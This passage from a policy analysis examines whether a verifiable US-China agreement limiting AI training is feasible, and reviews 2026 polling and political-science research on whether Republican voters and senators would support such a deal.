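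Harack and colleagues point out that new ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. AI verification technology could also widen what is politically possible, but governments would have to pay for the equipment and test it before they reached an agreement.

### Which agreements could be verification-first today

An agreement is verification-first only if each side can detect a serious violation from the day the limits take effect. A ban on publishing the weights of models that fail a shared test comes closest to meeting this standard, because both governments could see most violations for themselves. They could also exchange lists of their largest data centers and check each other's lists against satellite images and other intelligence. Neither measure would limit training, but the lists would give future inspectors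 a starting point.

The incident channel is worth having even without verification, so a sponsor would gain little by calling it verified. The understanding on military decisions can't be described as verified, and more technical work may not change that.

Governments cannot yet verify a cap that lets data centers keep operating, either. Harack and colleagues concluded that governments could not verify rules on data center computing now, but could after five years of serious effort. That forecast depends on equipment that engineers are still testing, and it applies less easily to a limit as low as 10^24 operations. Washington and Beijing could still sign a treaty before the equipment was ready if the treaty's limits took effect only after both sides had tested the inspections. The Senate could make this a condition of its consent and require the president to certify that American inspectors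 could detect a significant violation in time to respond.

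## Surveys and experiments on public support

Most Republican voters like the idea of Trump negotiating AI rules with China, but pollsters have told them little about what an agreement might require of the United States. None of the polls described below asked about Chinese inspectors in American data centers or a training limit that would bind both countries. Answers to related questions shift by more than 30 percentage points depending on the wording, which suggests that many Republicans have not made up their minds.

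### The most direct poll

Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters on May 8–10, 2026, just before Trump's visit to Beijing, and asked whether they would support him negotiating an AI agreement with China. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77 percent were in favor (47 percent strongly), 9 percent were against and 14 percent were unsure. The margin of error was 4 points.

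The wording probably explains some of it. Respondents heard that Trump could sit down with China and "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". They were told these rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from ever controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America set the global standard. The interviewers did not mention inspections, limits on American companies or anything China would receive in return.

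Forcing American rules on China is nearly the opposite of reciprocity, so a Republican who opposes every concession to Beijing could still say yes to the poll question. The poll is good evidence that Republican voters don't object to Trump talking to Xi about AI, but weak evidence that they would accept the concessions he might have to make.

Question order may also have raised support, because respondents had already answered eight questions about the dangers of AI and who should oversee it. One of those questions offered two kinds of mandatory government review, with "neither" as the only alternative.

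Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, paid for the poll. That same week, it urged the White House to require testing of frontier models, according to its press release (Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*). The release reported 77 percent support for Trump "directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China" but omitted the part about forcing China to agree.

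Cole Salvador, who argued for a verified agreement in his article for the America First Policy Institute, cited the poll as the view of Americans, although Morning Consult had surveyed only Republicans. A Republican sample is appropriate for judging what Republican senators would hear from their voters. It can't show whether Democrats, whose senators would have to supply most of the votes for a treaty, would like an agreement described as a victory for Trump.

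### Different questions, different answers

A week later, Fox News' pollsters asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI rules or act independently. Six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act independently, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

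The two polls don't necessarily conflict. A voter can want Trump to dictate terms to China and still not want Washington to coordinate with anyone. The phrase "other countries" may also have made some respondents think of the United Nations. Trump makes a similar distinction, rejecting global rules while talking to Xi. But an agreement with Beijing would involve compromise, so the Fox question may better predict how Republicans would react once they saw the terms.

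In June, AIPI, a think tank that favors stronger AI rules, gave survey respondents arguments for and against working with other countries on shared safety standards. The arguments against included claims that international agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow those companies down while China continued without restrictions. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 49 percent of Republicans still supported such cooperation, 33 percent opposed it and 18 percent were unsure.

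This is a fairer test than the Morning Consult question because respondents heard about the costs, but the agreement they judged left China out. An agreement that bound China would weaken the objection that Beijing would race ahead, though it would greatly strengthen the objection about foreign influence over American companies.

In the same survey, Republican support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative offered. Most Republicans chose the ban when AIPI offered no regulation as the alternative, but only 18 percent chose the ban over safety rules for companies.

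| How pollsters put the choice in 2026 | Republicans in favor | Republicans against, or for the alternative | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump forcing China to agree to American AI rules | 77% | 9% | 14% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries, after arguments on both sides | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| Coordinating with other countries on AI rules, or acting independently | About 40% | About 60% | Not reported |
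| Banning more powerful AI for now, or no regulation | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Banning more powerful AI for now, or safety rules for companies | 18% | 69% | 14% |

Neither the 56 percent nor the 18 percent alone describes what Republicans want, though a campaigner for a pause could quote the first and an opponent the second. Only about a third of AIPI's 1,007 respondents were Republicans, so the margin of error for Republicans is larger than the 4.2 points reported for the whole sample, probably around seven.

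### Worry about AI and the price of falling behind

Republican voters worry about losing control of AI. In AIPI's survey, 82 percent agreed that this is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. But people tend to agree with statements presented without a counterargument, and other pollsters found more moderate concern. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 24 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

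The Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed adults on September 24–28, during and just after Xi's visit to Washington. About eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Republicans agreed, but only about half said AI was developing too fast, compared with three quarters of Democrats. Republicans also gave more weight to competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

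Trump voters' support for caution on AI weakens when pollsters present faster Chinese progress as the tradeoff. In Politico's *Poll*, published in May 2026, 54 percent of Trump voters who did not identify with his MAGA movement prioritized safe, well-regulated AI, even if China developed faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42 percent choosing that option and 42 percent choosing to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China. Only 13 percent of all Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI.

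Surveys of the wider public have found similar results. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development to rapid advances meant to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. An earlier survey by America's New Majority Project found that the threat of Chinese leadership could weaken support for restrictions, but 66 percent of Republican respondents preferred policies that limited rapid development.

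These questions assume that China would be free to go faster if the US were cautious, but a verified agreement is meant to prevent that. Some of the MAGA voters who chose speed might accept a limit if China had to obey it too, while others would refuse to believe that China was obeying. A pollster could find out by repeating the Politico question with a third option, in which both countries slowed down and inspectors checked. This would be more informative than another question about whether AI is dangerous.

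### China as an enemy and as a party to a deal

Republicans strongly distrust China, but that does not rule out a deal. On May 11–12, Republican voters called China an enemy by 57 percent to 12 percent, according to Napolitan News Service's *As Trump Visits China, Human Rights and War Are Top of Mind* (2026). Among all voters, 47 percent called China an enemy, the lowest share the service had recorded.

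American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, surveyed 1,000 voters with YouGov on May 1–5. It classified 39 percent as strong China hawks, meaning that they saw China as a rival or adversary, opposed Chinese investment in the United States and opposed at least some chip exports to China. Yet 55 percent of these hawks wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi that increased economic cooperation, while 24 percent wanted him to take a hard line that would separate the two economies further.

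The responses suggest that many people who support individual tough measures also want their president to reach some kind of agreement. However, the question was about trade, so the responses do not show that hawks would accept limits on American AI.

Republican opinion is more inconsistent on technology sales. American Compass found that 67 percent of Republicans would prohibit any sale of AI chips to China. A few weeks later, *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey* (Shaw, Anderson and Classen, 2026) found that 61 percent of Republicans supported a trade deal that would ease restrictions on selling China advanced technology with possible military uses. In return, China would provide access to rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. Only 39 percent of Democrats supported the deal.

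The surveys also differed in substance, since "advanced technology" is broader than AI chips and the trade deal gave the United States something in return. Still, Republicans were much keener than Democrats to relax the controls. In January, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs had found the opposite pattern in general attitudes, with Democrats driving a rise in support for cooperation with China (The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (2026)). The most likely explanation is that respondents associated the trade deal with Trump, who had just returned from Beijing. If so, many Republican voters might accept an agreement that relaxed chip controls in exchange for inspections, as long as Trump offered it.

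Few Republicans share Trump's view that the United States is ahead in AI. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 17 percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning adults thought the United States was more advanced, 30 percent thought China was, 20 percent considered them equal and 33 percent were unsure. The argument that the leading country should not accept limits may therefore persuade senators more than it persuades their voters. Someone who believes China is ahead could welcome a cap that stopped its progress, or could insist that the United States catch up before accepting one.

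### Treaties, inspections and limits on both sides

The closest question about an AI treaty came from a University of Maryland survey, which asked whether the United States should work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. After considering arguments for and against, 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats favored it. Overall support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024.

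This result is surprising for a party whose president rejects global rules on AI. But the university's method measures what people think after weighing a balanced set of arguments, whereas in a real treaty debate most voters would hear a few slogans from politicians they already trusted. The proposed ban also covered a specific kind of weapon, while a limit on AI training would affect products that many voters use.

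Republican voters are not hostile to nuclear arms control either. In a May 2026 poll, YouGov's *Policy Support* (2026), 24 percent of Republicans supported allowing the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia to lapse with no replacement, 48 percent opposed it and 29 percent were unsure. The treaty was New START, which most Republican senators had voted against. The question did not mention that the treaty had lapsed under Trump, and mentioning it might have changed some answers.

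The Reagan Institute's survey is less encouraging for supporters of an agreement. During the war with Iran, its pollsters offered respondents three outcomes, one of which left the Iranian government in place in exchange for verifiable limits on its nuclear and weapons programs. Half of Republicans preferred to replace the government, while about half of Democrats preferred the negotiated limits. No serious American politician proposes to overthrow the Chinese government by force, so the choice with Beijing would be different. Still, voters who think the United States can win outright have less reason to accept verifiable limits.

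By the start of December 2026, apparently no public poll had asked Republicans about a mutual pause with China, reciprocal inspections or a treaty limiting AI training in both countries. A useful question would state what the United States would have to accept, for example that Chinese inspectors could enter American data centers if American inspectors could enter Chinese ones.

### Why a hawk's endorsement persuades

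Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, and few Americans accused him of weakness when he visited Mao Zedong in Beijing in 1972. Political scientists have since tried to explain why hawks might find it easier than doves to make peace. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi formalized one explanation in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). In their model, voters know less than the president about whether a policy is wise, so they draw conclusions from who proposes it. A hawk's signature suggests that an agreement is unusually good because hawks dislike agreements, whereas a dove might sign a bad one out of a general liking for them.

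A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a voter thinks an agreement is equally likely to help or harm American security, and that a politician endorses a share *g* of helpful agreements and a share *b* of harmful ones. After an endorsement, the voter should put the chance that the agreement is helpful at:

*g* ÷ (*g* + *b*)

The shares in this table are invented.

| Who endorses the agreement | Share of helpful agreements endorsed | Share of harmful agreements endorsed | Chance that this one is helpful |
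|---|---|---|---|
| A dove | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| A president who likes making deals | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| A China hawk | 60% | 10% | 86% |

A hawk's endorsement is persuasive because he would reject many bad agreements. His opposition is less informative than a dove's because he would also reject many good ones. If the hawk in the table refused to endorse the agreement, the voter should still think it had a 31 percent chance of being helpful, compared with 20 percent if the dove refused.

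*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, reports a series of survey experiments with American respondents. The experiments described a president as a hawk or a dove and varied whether he took a conciliatory step toward a foreign rival. Respondents were more willing to accept conciliation from the hawk. They had more confidence in the policy when he pursued it, which is consistent with the information argument, and also came to see him as more moderate. The hawk kept this advantage whether the attempt at peace succeeded or failed.

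In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued that a president often has to strengthen defense elsewhere to get an arms control treaty ratified, and that dovish presidents have to offer more because people doubt their commitment to security. Obama's promise of money for the nuclear weapons complex fits this account. For an AI agreement, the equivalent might be more spending on military AI or cyberdefense, or a law keeping the strictest chip controls in place.

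Both studies support the national security framing, though they suggest that the person making the argument matters as much as the argument. They are limited as evidence about AI because respondents read short descriptions of imaginary presidents but would already have opinions about a real one. A concession in a familiar kind of dispute is also easier to understand than a limit on training compute.

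### Whether Trump counts as a hawk

Trump would probably gain less from this effect than Reagan did. He has met Kim Jong Un, praised his own relationship with Xi and changed his policy on chip sales several times. A voter who expects him to announce a deal at almost any summit would learn little from his signing one. That puts him nearer the middle row of the table.

Trump has also withdrawn from three arms control agreements, so a supporter could argue that he leaves agreements he considers bad. But other presidents negotiated all three, so the withdrawals are better evidence of what he thinks of their agreements than of how strict he would be about his own.

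An endorsement from a China hawk in the Senate, such as Tom Cotton, who has sponsored chip restrictions, might be more persuasive than one from a longtime supporter. An expert who had publicly doubted that inspections could work would also be persuasive if he changed his mind. Sponsors of an agreement would therefore do better to win over one well-known skeptic than to collect statements from longtime supporters.

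Trump also has influence that does not depend on being a hawk. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some respondents that Trump supported a liberal position on an issue and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they thought was his, especially those who identified strongly with the party or knew little about politics. The issues were mostly domestic, but many Republicans have no firm position on AI, so his opinion could influence them even more on that subject.

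Support of this kind might last only as long as Trump's own, whereas a voter who accepts an agreement because a known skeptic examined the inspections would still have that reason after Trump leaves office.

Apparently no published experiment has tested how the framing of an AI agreement with China affects Republican voters. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by describing an agreement to different groups as a security measure, a safety measure or a trade deal, and varying who endorsed it and whether it included inspections. For now, the claim that a national security framing would win Republicans over rests on older experiments about other subjects and on the history of arms control.

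### Why approval need not become votes

In 1999, polls found that about four fifths of Americans, including most Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the nuclear test ban treaty, but only four Republican senators voted for it. The gap was so large because most supporters did not care enough about the treaty to punish a senator who opposed it.

Many Republican voters have not thought much about AI policy. *Trump and AI* (2026) found that in September 2026, 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were unsure. Only 2 percent of all voters were unsure about his performance as president. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center also found no established partisan divide on AI regulation. A senator can therefore vote either way on AI policy without expecting many voters to notice, at least until campaign advertisements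 shape their views.

This may change. In AIPI's June survey, 69 percent of Republicans expected AI to become a more important political issue. An accident serious enough to make voters demand an agreement could quickly raise AI's importance, but one that people blamed on China could just as easily make talks with Beijing impossible.

Republican senators also answer first to primary voters, who are a smaller and generally more conservative group than the general electorate. Richard Lugar, who helped win approval of New START in 2010, lost his 2012 primary by about 20 points. He listed his support for the treaty among the votes that had hurt him, along with those on bank bailouts and Supreme Court nominees, and a cautious senator would remember that. The split among Trump voters in the Politico poll matters for the same reason, since the MAGA voters, who were evenly divided about racing China,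 probably have more influence in a primary than in a general election.

Trump could protect senators from that danger by promising to endorse those who voted for his agreement, and he could also threaten those who opposed it. The protection would be strongest while he was in office, and senators facing re-election in 2028 would have to guess whether it would last until their primaries.

Organized opponents can matter more than a large but passive majority. In April 2013, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun purchases. A bill to require them got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number needed to end debate, after the National Rifle Association campaigned against it. Only four Republicans voted yes. Groups on both sides of the AI debate can now also reward and punish politicians. Politico reported that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections,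 were spending millions of dollars on the midterms to support candidates who favored or opposed regulation.

An AI agreement might face a less united industry than the gun bill did. Leaders of some frontier AI companies want slower development, while other leaders and many investors in these companies disagree. But companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips would have a strong reason to fund a campaign against a cap on training.

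Politicians may also misjudge what their voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed candidates for state legislatures in 2012 and 2014 and found that candidates from both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans by more than Democrats. If Republican senators make the same mistake about AI, reliable polls in their own states could reassure them. Those polls would have to describe the agreement's drawbacks, because the support behind the 77 percent figure could disappear once voters learned about the inspectors.

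Popular bills can also remain pending in Congress. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 by Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons, would protect employees who report safety risks at AI companies. Such reports would also help check compliance with an international agreement. In AIPI's survey, 70 percent of Republicans supported the bill after hearing arguments on both sides, but Congress was still considering it more than a year after its introduction.
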